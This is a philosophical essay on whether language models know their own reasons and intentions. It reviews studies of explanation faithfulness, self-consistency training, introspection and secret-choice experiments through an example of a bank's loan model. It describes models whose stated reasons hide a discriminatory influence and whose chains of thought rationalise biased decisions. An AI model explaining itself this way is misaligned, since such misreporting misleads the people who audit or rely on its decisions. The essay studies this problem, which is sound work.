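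Without the penalty, behaviour changed much more, and explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the new behaviour. The researchers propose that explanations have to agree with a model's current behaviour for most of training. When they replaced some correct explanations with random errors, the effect appeared only if at least about 70 per cent remained correct. The requirement can't be quite that simple, because explanations of Llama's behaviour also worked, although Llama's and Qwen's correct explanations initially agreed in only 53 per cent of cases.

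Guo and colleagues then copied activations between questions to see whether answers and explanations depended on the same parts of the computation. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too. The correlation across layers and text positions was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. They also taught the model to answer nonsense questions that contained hints, without teaching it to explain those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint in 90.5 per cent of cases, while a model that hadn't learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance.

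This is better evidence than a comparison with another model, because the explanations tracked the model's behaviour even when it differed from the examples the model was learning from. But the study covers one kind of influence at a time, and the question always named that influence. A clerk who asks "why?" doesn't know which influence to name, and a model that can say whether a hint mattered may still leave the hint out of its explanation if nobody asks about it.

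### Tendencies and single decisions

Suppose the bank's model in effect adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant gets 40 points for income, 8 for credit history and 3 more if they have a favoured name. The model approves the applicant if they have a favoured name, because the total is 51, but refuses them otherwise, because it is only 48.

If the model reports that it gives most weight to income, it is right about its general tendency, but that doesn't explain why the applicant with the wrong name failed. A model that knew all its weights exactly could work out from the application that the name was decisive, without access to what happened when it decided. But it would need to know them very accurately, because reports that correlate at 0.75 with the real weights could easily miss an influence of three points.

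Betley's and Plunkett's experiments concern tendencies like these. The studies of hints come closer to single decisions, because researchers ask the model about a particular question. But the model reads that question again and predicts what it would do, so it doesn't have to use the state that led to an earlier decision.

When a model explains an earlier answer, it usually makes no difference that it is rereading the text, because rereading repeats much of the same computation. It does matter if the software picked an unlikely token at random, or if someone has trained the model further since it gave the answer. Concept injection tests access to a current state more directly, though the injected concept isn't a reason for anything. None of these studies shows that a model can report, without prompting, what determined an ordinary decision it made earlier.

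### Making description and behaviour agree

If a model says that it ignores applicants' names and doesn't, developers can train it to admit that names influence it, or they can train it to ignore them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat these as two ways of reaching the same goal. They argue that developers usually train and assess each response separately, which misses failures that only show up when responses are compared. They propose scoring sets of responses together. For a description $d$ and a set of decisions $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a simple score would be

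$$\phi(d, y_1, \dots, y_n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \text{ fits the decisions} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Training then raises the average score. Pres and colleagues call it self-description when $d$ is changed to fit the decisions, and self-alignment when the decisions are changed to fit $d$. Li and colleagues had already suggested changing the decisions when an explanation is inaccurate but describes how a model ought to behave. For example, "I refused because of the income" is inaccurate if the decision depended on a name, but it describes a good rule for making decisions.

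Self-alignment would make the model's explanations more accurate by changing its decisions to fit them, but it wouldn't make the model any better at discovering its reasons. An outsider who knew how the developers had trained the model could give the same explanations with the same accuracy, so this kind of training can produce reliable statements without privileged access.

Good behaviour also doesn't score higher than bad. A model that openly rejected people because of their names would be perfectly consistent, and a model could avoid contradiction by giving vague descriptions or refusing everyone. Pres and colleagues therefore want developers to combine consistency with other objectives, and accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. The training covers only the cases that developers think to compare. If they never vary the name, the model can keep saying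 that only income matters, even if names affect its decisions.

### Whether knowing one's reasons requires an advantage

Privileged access is an advantage over other observers, and one can normally know something without having that advantage. If Tom sat through all of Ines's meetings and came to understand her decisions as well as she does, she would still know why she made them. Similarly, a model may know why it made a decision even if another model explains that decision just as accurately. The match shows only that the first model's accuracy is no evidence of a special source. The two might even have reached the same explanation in different ways, one from the transcript and the other from its own activations.

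Some theories of human self-knowledge, such as Ryle's, don't require a person to have any special advantage over an outside observer. On such a theory, a model without causal access to its computation could still know its reason by soundly inferring from the transcript that a hint had persuaded it.

An advantage over outside observers matters more for whether anyone should take the model's word. People usually defer to Ines about her reasons because they assume she is better placed to know them. If a second model could explain the bank's decisions equally well, the clerk would have no reason to prefer the first model's account, and could ask whichever was cheaper or less likely to conceal something. Song, Lederman and colleagues care about the comparison because they want to know when asking a model about itself could replace an outside evaluation.

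A model most needs inside information in borderline cases, where the application supports an innocent explanation as well as the true one. If it can't resubmit the application under another name, as the clerk can, it will only be guessing unless it knows its own tendencies accurately or has some trace of what happened when it decided.

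## Whether giving good reasons for an answer counts as knowing one's reasons

A model might explain every refusal by citing the applicant's low income, without checking how it made the decision. If low income is usually the reason, the explanation will usually be right. Theories of self-knowledge differ on whether such an explanation ever amounts to knowledge.

### One hundred refusals

Suppose the clerk resubmits 100 refused applications under other names. Ten now succeed, so the name decided those refusals. The other 90 fail under any name, and further checks show that income decided them. The model's stated reason was income in all 100 cases. Its explanations were therefore correct for 90 of the refusals but wrong for the ten that an auditor would most want to find.

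A clerk who knew these totals would put the chance that the name decided a particular refusal at 10 per cent. After reading the model's explanation, she should put it at

$$P(\text{name decided} \mid \text{model cites income}) = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} = 0.1.$$

The 1s are the probabilities that the model cites income when the name decided the outcome and when income decided it. Because they are equal, she cannot tell from the explanation which one decided it.

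Another model might make the same decisions but sometimes detect the name's influence. It might cite the name in six of the ten refusals that were due to the name and, mistakenly, in nine of the 90 that were due to income.

| | Always cites income | Sometimes cites the name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations out of 100 | 90 | 87 |
| Correct explanations of the ten refusals that the name decided | 0 | 6 |
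| Chance that the name decided, if the model cites income | 10% | 4.7% |
| Chance that the name decided, if the model cites the name | — | 40% |

An auditor would much prefer the model that sometimes cites the name, even though it is right less often, because its explanations are responsive to the truth, meaning that what it cites varies with what determined its answer. The other model is usually right, but what it cites doesn't depend on what determined its answer.

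The 90 per cent figure also doesn't show that the wrong explanations all go to applicants with disfavoured names, the only people whose names can count against them. If 25 of the 100 applicants have such names, the model that always cites income is right about 15 of them, or 60 per cent, and right about all 75 of the others.

### If knowledge requires a causal link

Comșa and Shanahan require a causal link only for introspection, but someone could require one for any knowledge of one's own reasons. On this strict view, the model that always cites income never knows why it refused anyone, even in the 90 cases where it is right. Sarkar is even stricter about the word "explanation" and denies that it really applies to such outputs.

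However, a causal chain from the reason to the report is not enough for the strict view. The low income caused the refusal, which prompted the clerk's question, which prompted the model's explanation. But the model would have given the same explanation if the name had caused the refusal. The strict view has to require causal access, which would make the explanation depend on the actual reason.

This standard is demanding for people too, but if Keeling is right that people's actual reasons tend to come to mind first, Ines could meet it by looking for good reasons. The strict view therefore rules out a task-grounded explanation only when whatever drove the answer has no influence on which good reasons are found. It rules out the explanation from the model that always cites income, because that model cites income no matter what drove its answer.

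### When the answer and the explanation share a source

In the 90 refusals that income decided, the low income in the application leads the model to refuse. When the clerk asks why, the model processes the application again, and the low income leads it to cite income:

$$\text{refusal} \leftarrow \text{low income} \rightarrow \text{explanation}.$$

The explanation matches the refusal because both are based on the same good reason, not because the process behind the refusal caused the explanation. Ines and Tom would likewise agree about a file they had read separately.

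A simple test could mistake this for self-knowledge. Suppose the clerk raises the applicant's income and adds several missed payments. The model now refuses because of the missed payments, and it cites them. The answer and the explanation change together, as they would if the model knew its own reasons. To tell whether it does, researchers have to keep the application the same and change how the model decides, for example by retraining it to ignore income.

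It would be better if the answer and the explanation shared a source inside the model. In Fernández's account of how people know their beliefs, one state of the thinker supports both the belief and her statement that she has it. In the bank's model, a single internal assessment that the income is too low might drive both the refusal and the explanation. Atkinson and colleagues found something similar for the preferences of fictional characters. In the versions of a model that reported accurately, the same parts guided its choices and its reports. An explanation with an internal source depends on the model's state, so if the model had judged the income adequate, it would not have cited income as a reason.

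Even that doesn't help in the ten cases that the name decided. In those cases, the model may well have judged the income to be low, but not low enough to refuse someone with a favoured name. That assessment produces the explanation, but it didn't settle the decision. The clerk wanted to know whether the assessment was decisive, and the explanation depends only on whether the model made it. Kinakin's objection to Keeling raised the same problem about people.

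If a model's answers and explanations draw on the same internal source, the model could know which considerations generally influence its answers. To know which of them decided a particular answer, it would also need its explanation to depend on how those considerations combined in that case.

### If being usually right is enough

Byrne requires less. His inference from "he will default" to "I believe that he will default" must give a true conclusion for a language model too, if the model has beliefs and the premise is one of them. But a model can continue from a sentence that an experimenter has put in its turn, and it isn't clear that doing so means it believes the sentence.

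Byrne didn't offer his schema as a way of knowing one's reasons. The corresponding inference would be

$$\frac{p \text{ is a good reason to refuse}}{\text{I refused because } p}$$

and it has no such guarantee. The shopper who praised the sheerness of her stockings could sincerely believe the premise and still be wrong about why she chose them. What carries over from Byrne's account is the requirement that a belief be safe, so that it could not easily have been false.

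The same explanation can be safe for one refusal and unsafe for another. The model described earlier approves anyone with 50 points and gives three extra points for a favoured name. An applicant without a favoured name who scores 20 would fail under any name, and no small change to her application would alter that. The explanation that her income was too low is therefore true and safe. For an applicant who scores 46, the explanation is also true, because a favoured name would only take her to 49. But it could easily have been false. If her credit history had earned her one more point, a favoured name would have taken her to 50, and her name would have made the difference between refusal and approval.

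On this view, the model knows why it refused the applicant with 20 points but not why it refused the one with 46, although it gives the same explanation for both and is right both times. That seems sensible, because the model counts as knowing its reasons where good reasons clearly determine the answer, which is also where people are most likely to be right about themselves.

Judging the method by its reliability still leaves the problem of which cases to compare. The explanation is right for 90 per cent of all refused applicants, but for 60 per cent of those with disfavoured names and 100 per cent of the rest. Anyone measuring reliability has to choose one of these groups, and the idea of reliability doesn't determine which. The same problem arises when we ask what could easily have happened, because we have to decide whether giving an applicant a different name is a small change.

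The source of this reliability is also odd. If the bank's developers removed the influence of names, all of the model's explanations would become correct, even though it would produce them exactly as before. A reliabilist can accept this, since eyesight also becomes more reliable when someone turns on the light. But eyesight in good light responds to what is in front of the eyes, whereas the model's explanations would be correct without responding to anything about how it decided.

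### A right to assume that reasons decide

Moran's theory starts from a right to assume that one's reasons shape one's attitudes, rather than from accuracy. If the bank's model had this right, it could answer "why did you refuse?" by considering the case for refusing. The ten refusals caused by the name would be exceptions to an assumption it was entitled to make.

Moran's argument gives the right to make the assumption only to thinkers who can't do without it, and the bank's model may not be one of them. It can process an application, recommend refusal and write an explanation without assuming anything about how its recommendations arise. But it would be pointless for Ines to weigh the evidence about an applicant if she thought it wouldn't affect her conclusion.

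A model comes closest to her position when it reasons before it answers and the reasoning determines the answer. But chains of thought don't always work this way. The model that treated the same debt ratio as disqualifying for an applicant of one religion and tolerable for an applicant of another had written its reasoning first. It seems to have adjusted the weight it gave the ratio to suit the decision, or whatever was driving the decision.

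Tyler Burge derives a similar right from responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that rational agents have an obligation to keep their beliefs consistent and in line with their evidence. They can meet this obligation only by relying on their judgements about what they believe, so they are entitled to do so. The argument would apply to a model only if the model itself had this obligation. Developers try to make models consistent, and a bank may owe its applicants consistent treatment, but neither fact shows that the model has any obligation.

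The model's record may be a simpler basis for assuming that income decided this refusal, but it wouldn't give the model the entitlement Moran wanted, which people have only in their own case. If tests show that income decides nine refusals in ten, the assumption is reasonable. But a clerk who knew the record could make the same assumption about the model on the same evidence, with as much right as the model.

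Evidence can also override this right, whatever its basis. Once the clerk shows the model that ten applications succeeded when she changed the names, it has a specific reason to doubt its explanations in cases involving disfavoured names. A person who saw those results and still cited income without qualification would be unreasonable, however much she needed to trust her own deliberation in general.

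Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, questions whether agency requires a special kind of self-knowledge. She argues that the features agentialists associate with believing and intending belong to agency more generally, and appear whenever someone's reasons for acting can lead directly to action. Such an agent might still learn about her own attitudes from evidence. If Gertler is right, a model could decide every application for good reasons and still have to find out what those reasons were.

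Moran's theory therefore relies on the thinker's answer following her reasons, so that when she states her reasons, she also states what settles the answer. It doesn't require a good record or a responsive explanation. In the ten refusals, the answer followed something other than the reasons.

### Reasons that become true afterwards

Victoria McGeer thinks that describing one's own mind is partly a way of making a commitment. Someone who says she wants to go to the beach takes on an ordinary obligation to go when she gets the chance, or to tell people if she changes her mind. Other people rely on such statements to predict what she will do. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGeer writes that we don't just wait to see whether our actions fit what we have said about ourselves, but "make them make sense". Her view doesn't rest on the claim that we form attitudes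 for reasons, so it covers wants as well as beliefs and intentions.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) applies this idea to explanations of decisions. He imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. Even if she actually rejected the applicant for another reason, she now has a motive to treat experience as important, because colleagues will criticise her if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. Her explanation can therefore become an accurate guide to her later decisions.

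His evidence includes later experiments on choice blindness. People who had defended a photograph they hadn't chosen tended to pick it when they saw the same pair again. In another study, people received false feedback about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted it, and their changed attitudes lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for them.

These results show that people stick to choices they have defended, but not that the reasons they gave began to guide them. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people who had praised a woman's dark hair then preferred dark-haired women in new pairs of photographs. Peters also argues that people must usually live up to their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That is weak evidence, since such inconsistencies are hard to see. The clerk, for example, would never have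 noticed the name's influence if she hadn't resubmitted the applications.

Peters contrasts people with systems in which one program decides and a separate program explains. Suppose an algorithm uses a prisoner's ethnicity to predict that he will reoffend, and the explaining program attributes the prediction to his age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation is false and will remain false until a programmer steps in, because the program that explains can't influence the one that decides.

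A language model both makes decisions and explains them, so this contrast applies to it only in part. Its explanation stays in the transcript, where it can affect the model's later decisions in the same conversation. The explanation doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless someone has stored it or used it in training. Developers can train a model to decide in ways that fit its descriptions, but then the developers, rather than the model, are making its decisions match what it said.

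Suppose they succeed, and names have no effect on the next 100 refusals. The model's general statement that it refuses people for low income is now true, and so are its new explanations. But the ten applicants from the first batch were still refused because of their names, and Peters accepts that a commitment can't change the cause of a past decision. McGeer's view can explain how someone comes to know what sort of decision-maker she is, because she is partly deciding it, but it can't make a wrong answer to "why did you refuse me?" correct.

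The view also reverses the dependence that the strict causal view requires. Later decisions have to depend on the explanation, but the explanation doesn't have to depend on what caused the original decision. Researchers can measure whether later decisions depend on the explanation by comparing a model's decisions before and after it has explained itself.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad ran a small test of whether a model stands by its commitments. He used Robert Brandom's theory, on which a speaker who gives a reason is answerable for what follows from it and must withdraw it if it conflicts with something else she accepts. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model recommended regulation instead of a ban, partly because such companions can give people genuine comfort. He then asked it to suppose that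 long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. It agreed that this conflicted with its earlier answer and that a ban would be easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort.

Muhammad concludes that the model described a revision without making one. This seems too harsh, because he had only stipulated the studies. A person asked to imagine contrary evidence might also say what she would conclude from it without giving up her opinion. A better test of commitment in McGeer's sense would be what the model did afterwards.

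### Whether a model has any reasons to know

These theories all presuppose that the model has a reason it could know. "Because the income is too low" can mean more than that the income caused the refusal. In *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag distinguishes an explanatory use of "because", which concerns a supposed fact, from a use in which the speaker expresses her reason. On his account, "because" in the second use operates on her belief that the income is too low, and her reason is a mental state. If the bank's model has no beliefs, its sentence cannot express a reason in this second sense.

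Some philosophers think we can talk about a machine's reasons without settling this. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that don't faithfully describe how a network computes its predictions. He thinks an explanation in terms like those we use for people's beliefs and aims is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, as long as the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. The model that always cites income would do quite well by this standard, because its explanation tracks most of its behaviour.

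Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set a higher standard. They count a piece of information as a system's motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of it. An explanation must therefore cite information that actually contributed to the output, though it can leave out minor contributions.

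Their main example shows why a plausible reason isn't enough. Herbert, a personnel manager, wants to keep an applicant called April in the running, but the software ranks her near the bottom. He can resolve the disagreement sensibly only if he knows what the software relied on. If it reports that she has less experience than the others, he can check. But suppose the report is true and the software actually marked her down for being a Black woman. Herbert will confirm that she has less experience and perhaps give way. The good reason makes a bad recommendation harder to resist, so Herbert needs a responsive explanation.

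Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues that opaque AI systems have no motivating reasons. Some theories explain motivating reasons in terms of the agent's causal or dispositional states. Graff objects that it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision. Other theories hold that an explanation by reasons shows the decision in a favourable light from the decider's point of view. This requires a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and an explainer who can accurately answer questions about why the decision seemed right. Graff thinks that opaque models and the tools for explaining them fail these conditions, and that talk of the models' reasons encourages people to rely on the models too much.

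Graff's targets are classifiers with explanation tools attached. A chatbot, unlike these, can answer follow-up questions. If asked why a low income matters, the bank's model will explain repayments and risk at whatever length the user wants. But it is disputed whether such answers are accurate about the model, so fluency alone doesn't satisfy Graff's condition.

In the ten bad refusals, the name could be the model's motivating reason, and a bad one, on Baum and colleagues' functional account, but on Graff's view it was only a cause. Either way, the model gave the clerk the wrong answer about what decided those cases. If Graff is right, though, the model didn't know its reasons in the other 90 cases either, because it had none, and at most it described a cause correctly.

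In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova thinks there is no one behind a chatbot's answers who could have reasons for them. Following Jonathan Birch, she points out that each step in a conversation with a chatbot is processed separately and may run in a different data centre. The chatbot appears to be one continuous speaker, but she finds no evidence that it has a person's psychological continuity. She compares its reports to a fictional character's diary, which can contain convincing self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

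That argument is less relevant to the loan example than it may seem. The model's parameters and the results it stored when processing the application can last from the refusal to the explanation. They may not make up a continuous subject, but they are enough to give the model a stable tendency to refuse people with low incomes, which a later statement can describe correctly or incorrectly.

Her other main argument is more damaging to task-grounded explanations. When people introspect, she says, they can't be wrong about whose state they are reporting. Someone who feels a pain knows that it is hers. A model that relies on the text of a conversation can be wrong about this, because the text would support the same conclusions about any other system that had written it. Some models in Wu's experiments made this mistake when they defended a choice that the experimenter had falsely attributed to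 them. But the argument shows only that such a model isn't introspecting. Someone who reads her old diary to find out why she left a job could in principle be reading her sister's by mistake, but if the diary is hers, she may still learn the reason.

### The case for crediting models with minds

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite position. They start from what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. In their view, answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Something that selects actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that such models are full cognitive agents, although they leave consciousness aside. *Deflating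 Deflationism* (2025) calls their broad defense of models' mental lives exceptional, since most writers argue about one capacity at a time.

They present this as an argument from evidence, so the connections needn't hold in every possible creature, and imagining a machine that answers questions without understanding them doesn't refute the argument. They say we don't become less suspicious of a man standing over a corpse with a knife merely because he could conceivably be innocent. They also reject the inference from "it predicts text" to "it only predicts text", which would be like inferring that a painting has no artistic value because it consists of pigment and oil.

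At the other extreme, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. On this view, a model's explanation of its reasons would be neither true nor false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) examines separately whether models have the internal representations and the dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions would require.

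Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that the bank's model has beliefs, goals and reasons, it may not know its reasons, and their argument supports the first claim much more than the second. They infer knowledge from correct answers to a variety of questions, and compare this to a teacher's use of tests. The model correctly answers "why did you refuse?" 90 times in 100, but it is always asked the same question and always cites income. A student could likewise score 90 per cent on a true-or-false test by writing "true" every time, if 90 of the 100 statements were true. A teacher who noticed the pattern would not conclude that the student knew the subject, because she would have given the same answers whatever the questions had been.

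*Introspective Machines* (2024) rejects five objections to the idea that models introspect, including that reinforcement learning distorts their self-reports and that they deny having inner lives. It also suggests that models might become better than people at knowing themselves, because their skill at finding patterns may give them a better theory of how minds work. Such a theory would help them interpret themselves. It could make a model right about itself more often and, with the right evidence, could also reveal that a name influenced a refusal. A theory that gave the same explanation for every refusal would only make the model right more often.

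### Moore's paradox and what models say they believe

G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. Philosophers have since used such sentences to argue about self-knowledge. Sydney Shoemaker imagined a rational person who could recognise her own beliefs only as an outsider would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that such a person is impossible, because she would fall into judgements like the one in Moore's sentence, which a rational person wouldn't make.

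If that is right, a speaker's grasp of what is wrong with Moore's sentence might seem to be a sign of self-knowledge. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this grasp in twelve language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families. They built sentences from 200 statements and asked the models whether a speaker who sincerely uttered them made sense. Except for Haiku with reasoning switched on, the models accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do.

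Changing the situation made the models more likely to accept the sentences, but paraphrasing didn't, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the models' acceptance of the whole sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. This makes sense because someone who reads a sentence aloud isn't vouching for it.

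The researchers then looked for the source of these judgements. They asked each model what a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, which situations a speaker might be in if she said a particular sentence. A model that understood speakers by considering what it would say in their place should have given matching answers, but the models didn't. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that something is true but she believes the opposite. When asked what a speaker could say in this situation, the models answered that she could only deny the statement. When given Moore's sentence, they answered that a speaker in this same situation might have said it. Reasoning made such mismatches more common.

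The models often recalled the paradox in their reasoning and applied a rule about it. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The reasoning texts alone would be doubtful evidence for this, because a model's reasoning can leave out what produced its answer. The mismatches are better evidence because they come from the answers.

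The study weakens an argument that models know their own beliefs, though it doesn't test whether they do, because it concerns judgements about Robin. A model that never produces "it is raining, but I don't believe it" may be following a rule about which sentences go together. It would pair "it is raining" with "I believe that it is raining" whether or not it had found out anything about itself. On Byrne's account this might still be knowledge, provided the model believes that it is raining. The bank's model can learn a similar rule, that a refusal goes with a remark about income, and in ten of a hundred cases the rule will give the wrong reason.

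## What a model can know about its own intentions

If the bank's model gives the wrong reason for a refusal, nothing it says later can make that reason right. But the clerk can also ask what the model is doing now, or what it will do with the next application. People usually answer such questions without looking for evidence, perhaps because the answer is up to them. The same might be true of a model, provided it has an intention to report or can form one by answering.

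### Knowing what one is doing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the puzzles about intention begin with three uses of the word. Ines can intend to finish a file by Friday, she can open the file with the intention of checking an income, and she can be checking it intentionally. G. E. M. Anscombe, in her book *Intention* (1957), thought that all three involved a single concept, which she approached through the question "Why?". On her account, an action is intentional only if it makes sense to ask the agent for her reason, and it makes no sense to ask if she can honestly reply that she didn't know she was doing it. In an example from Newstead's *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (2009), a man who didn't know that he was sawing a plank wasn't sawing it intentionally, even if he was doing something else on purpose.

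People who act intentionally know what they are doing, and Anscombe claims that they know it "without observation". *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* (Teichman, 2022) traces the idea to Wittgenstein's remarks on how we know the position of our limbs. Ines can say that her knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a tingle. Anscombe still counts this as knowledge, because Ines could be wrong.

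An action, unlike the position of a knee, depends on how the agent understands it. Schwenkler's *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’* gives the example of a woman called Vashti, who is moving her hand. If someone keeps asking why, she answers that she is cracking an egg, then that it is for a soufflé, then that the soufflé is for her daughter's breakfast. Her answers give the order of means and ends in what she is doing. An observer could work out the same order by watching her, but Vashti's understanding is part of what gives her movements that order. If she were only practising cracking eggs, the same movement would belong to a different action. Anscombe therefore borrows Thomas Aquinas's phrase and calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge comes from the things it is about.

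Anscombe means that the knowledge is what Aristotle called a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, as a meaning makes some marks on paper a word. She doesn't mean that a thought pushes the hand. Many philosophers have found the claim hard to believe, since Vashti can't tell whether the egg has cracked without looking. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on a form to make a stack of carbon copies. The man may intentionally succeed without knowing whether the bottom copies are legible.

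Schwenkler thinks people can be mistaken about what they are intentionally doing, can do things intentionally without knowing it, and can rely on their eyes to find out what they are doing. On his reading, their knowledge is practical because they use it to guide what they do, even if it comes from perception. Newstead stays closer to Anscombe and argues that mistakes about one's immediate actions have to be exceptional, because if what people did rarely matched what they took themselves to be doing, nobody could say what they intended.

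### From a decision to an intention

Even if Ines reliably does what she intends, she can predict her actions from her intentions only if she knows what she intends. Sarah Paul holds that people know what they intend because they have decided what to do. Her view applies even when reasons don't settle the choice. Someone facing twenty identical cans of soup has no reason to prefer any of them, but she picks one and knows which one she means to take. A runner who comes to a fork may choose the right-hand path without weighing anything.

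On Paul's account, the runner infers her intention from her decision. Deciding is a conscious event, and she knows what she is deciding as she does it, because if she thinks "it's settled, I'll go right" and takes this as a decision, she has decided. The decision normally puts her into a lasting state of intending to go right, in which she will plan around going right and avoid doing anything incompatible with it. She is therefore entitled to conclude that she intends to go right, without having studied her behaviour or found a good reason for her choice.

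A person can decide to do something without coming to intend it. Paul describes Anna, who decides to end a love affair but wants so strongly to continue it that she may never have intended to end it. Paul considers such cases rare. When someone doesn't do what she decided to do, we usually suppose that she changed her mind or is putting it off. Forgetting a decision is a more common problem.

Paul's account requires less than Anscombe's because it covers only people's knowledge of what they intend. Paul thinks people have to infer what they are actually doing. But the account still requires that the person made a decision. If the runner drifted to the right without deciding anything, she has no decision from which to infer that she intended to go right.

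### Doing, going to do, and having done

Suppose Ines is typing a letter and says, "I'm refusing this application." Her understanding of what she is typing helps make the statement true, since the same keystrokes could have been a test of the bank's template. If she says, "I'll refuse the next one if the payslips are missing," she has no action to observe yet. Newstead similarly describes a teacher who knows what she is going to write on the board because she has planned it. Ines may have decided earlier, or she may be deciding as she speaks. But if she says, "I refused the last one because the income was too low," her present decisions are irrelevant. Anscombe framed her question in the present tense, and Teichman points out that "Why did you?" also involves memory.

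A language model can state what it is doing, what it will do, and why it did something. When a bank's model writes "I am refusing this application", the sentence may itself be the refusal, in which case it can hardly be wrong. "I am rechecking the figures" is more likely to be wrong, because the model can write it without checking anything. "I will refuse if the payslips are missing" becomes part of the transcript that later passes take as input, so it can make that refusal more likely. "I refused because of the income" can affect later output, but not the refusal it explains.

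A sentence that a model writes affects its later tokens through ordinary causation, not the formal causation Anscombe had in mind. Even so, a model's statement about what it will do can help bring about what it describes, which a statement about its past cannot do. It is unclear whether the model contains anything for a statement about its future to describe before it makes that statement.

### Choosing a number in secret

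People can make a choice and keep it to themselves. If Tom asks Ines to think of a number, she can pick 7, say only "done", and reveal the number later. Language models can imitate this exchange quite convincingly. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examined what happens when they do.

Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options. The instructions told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At this point every run of the game has the same transcript, and a model's state depends only on its fixed parameters and the transcript it has processed. If $x$ is the transcript up to "DONE" and $q$ the later question about which option the model chose, then the answer $a$ comes from the distribution

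$$P(a \mid x, q),$$

which is the same in every run. The models' answers were spread across the ten options. When one run produces "3" and another "7", the difference can only have arisen when the software picked the token. Neither run contained a choice that the other lacked.

This rules out only a choice that differs from run to run. The shared state could still favour one option, say 7. If that counts as the model's secret choice, the model misreports it whenever it answers "3". And if the model favours 7 when asked, that doesn't show it had settled on 7 beforehand, because the question is new text and changes the state from which the model answers.

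The models could keep track of a secret choice when they were given one. In another version, the prompt stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. When asked for their choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When Shkolnikov asked instead for the value listed beside the chosen option, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also had the software sample a choice and add it to the transcript. The models' later answers favoured that choice about 99 per cent of the time.

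Their explanations followed the same pattern. Once sampling had produced a choice, the models explained it, whichever it was. If the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that option 8 was even-numbered, they gave that reason. Shkolnikov concludes that a later explanation can make sense of a choice without showing that the stated reason caused it. Runs that started from the same state produced different choices, so nothing in the model made one run choose 3 and another choose 7, and the explanations can't identify such a cause.

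The result also affects how to interpret an apparent change of mind. Yifan Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret at several points in a guessing game and took the drift in their answers as evidence of unstable internal beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no secret existed and almost none when the prompt stated one. A model that answers "3" and later "8" may therefore never have chosen either number.

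On Paul's account, Ines knows what number she intends to reveal because she decided on it. The model had no such decision to rely on, at least none that distinguished its run from any other. Models may still have intentions before they state them. For example, an application with no income may put the bank's model into a state that leads to refusal on almost every run, before anyone asks about it. The secret choice is more like the soup cans, where no option is better than the others. People can make such a choice silently, but these models made it only when a token was picked.

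### Did you mean to say that?

Even in its own turn, a model may produce a word it was not inclined to produce. In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov asked the two models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The software's settings usually ruled out the false answer. When they didn't, about one in five sampled answers was false. In some of those cases the model's scores had favoured the true answer, so the model could reasonably call the false one an accident.

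Lindsey tested whether models can recognise a more artificial sort of accident. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

That answer alone reveals little, because anyone who reads the transcript can see that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the inserted word appeared. The text was unchanged, but Claude Opus 4.1 then often said that it had meant to say "bread".

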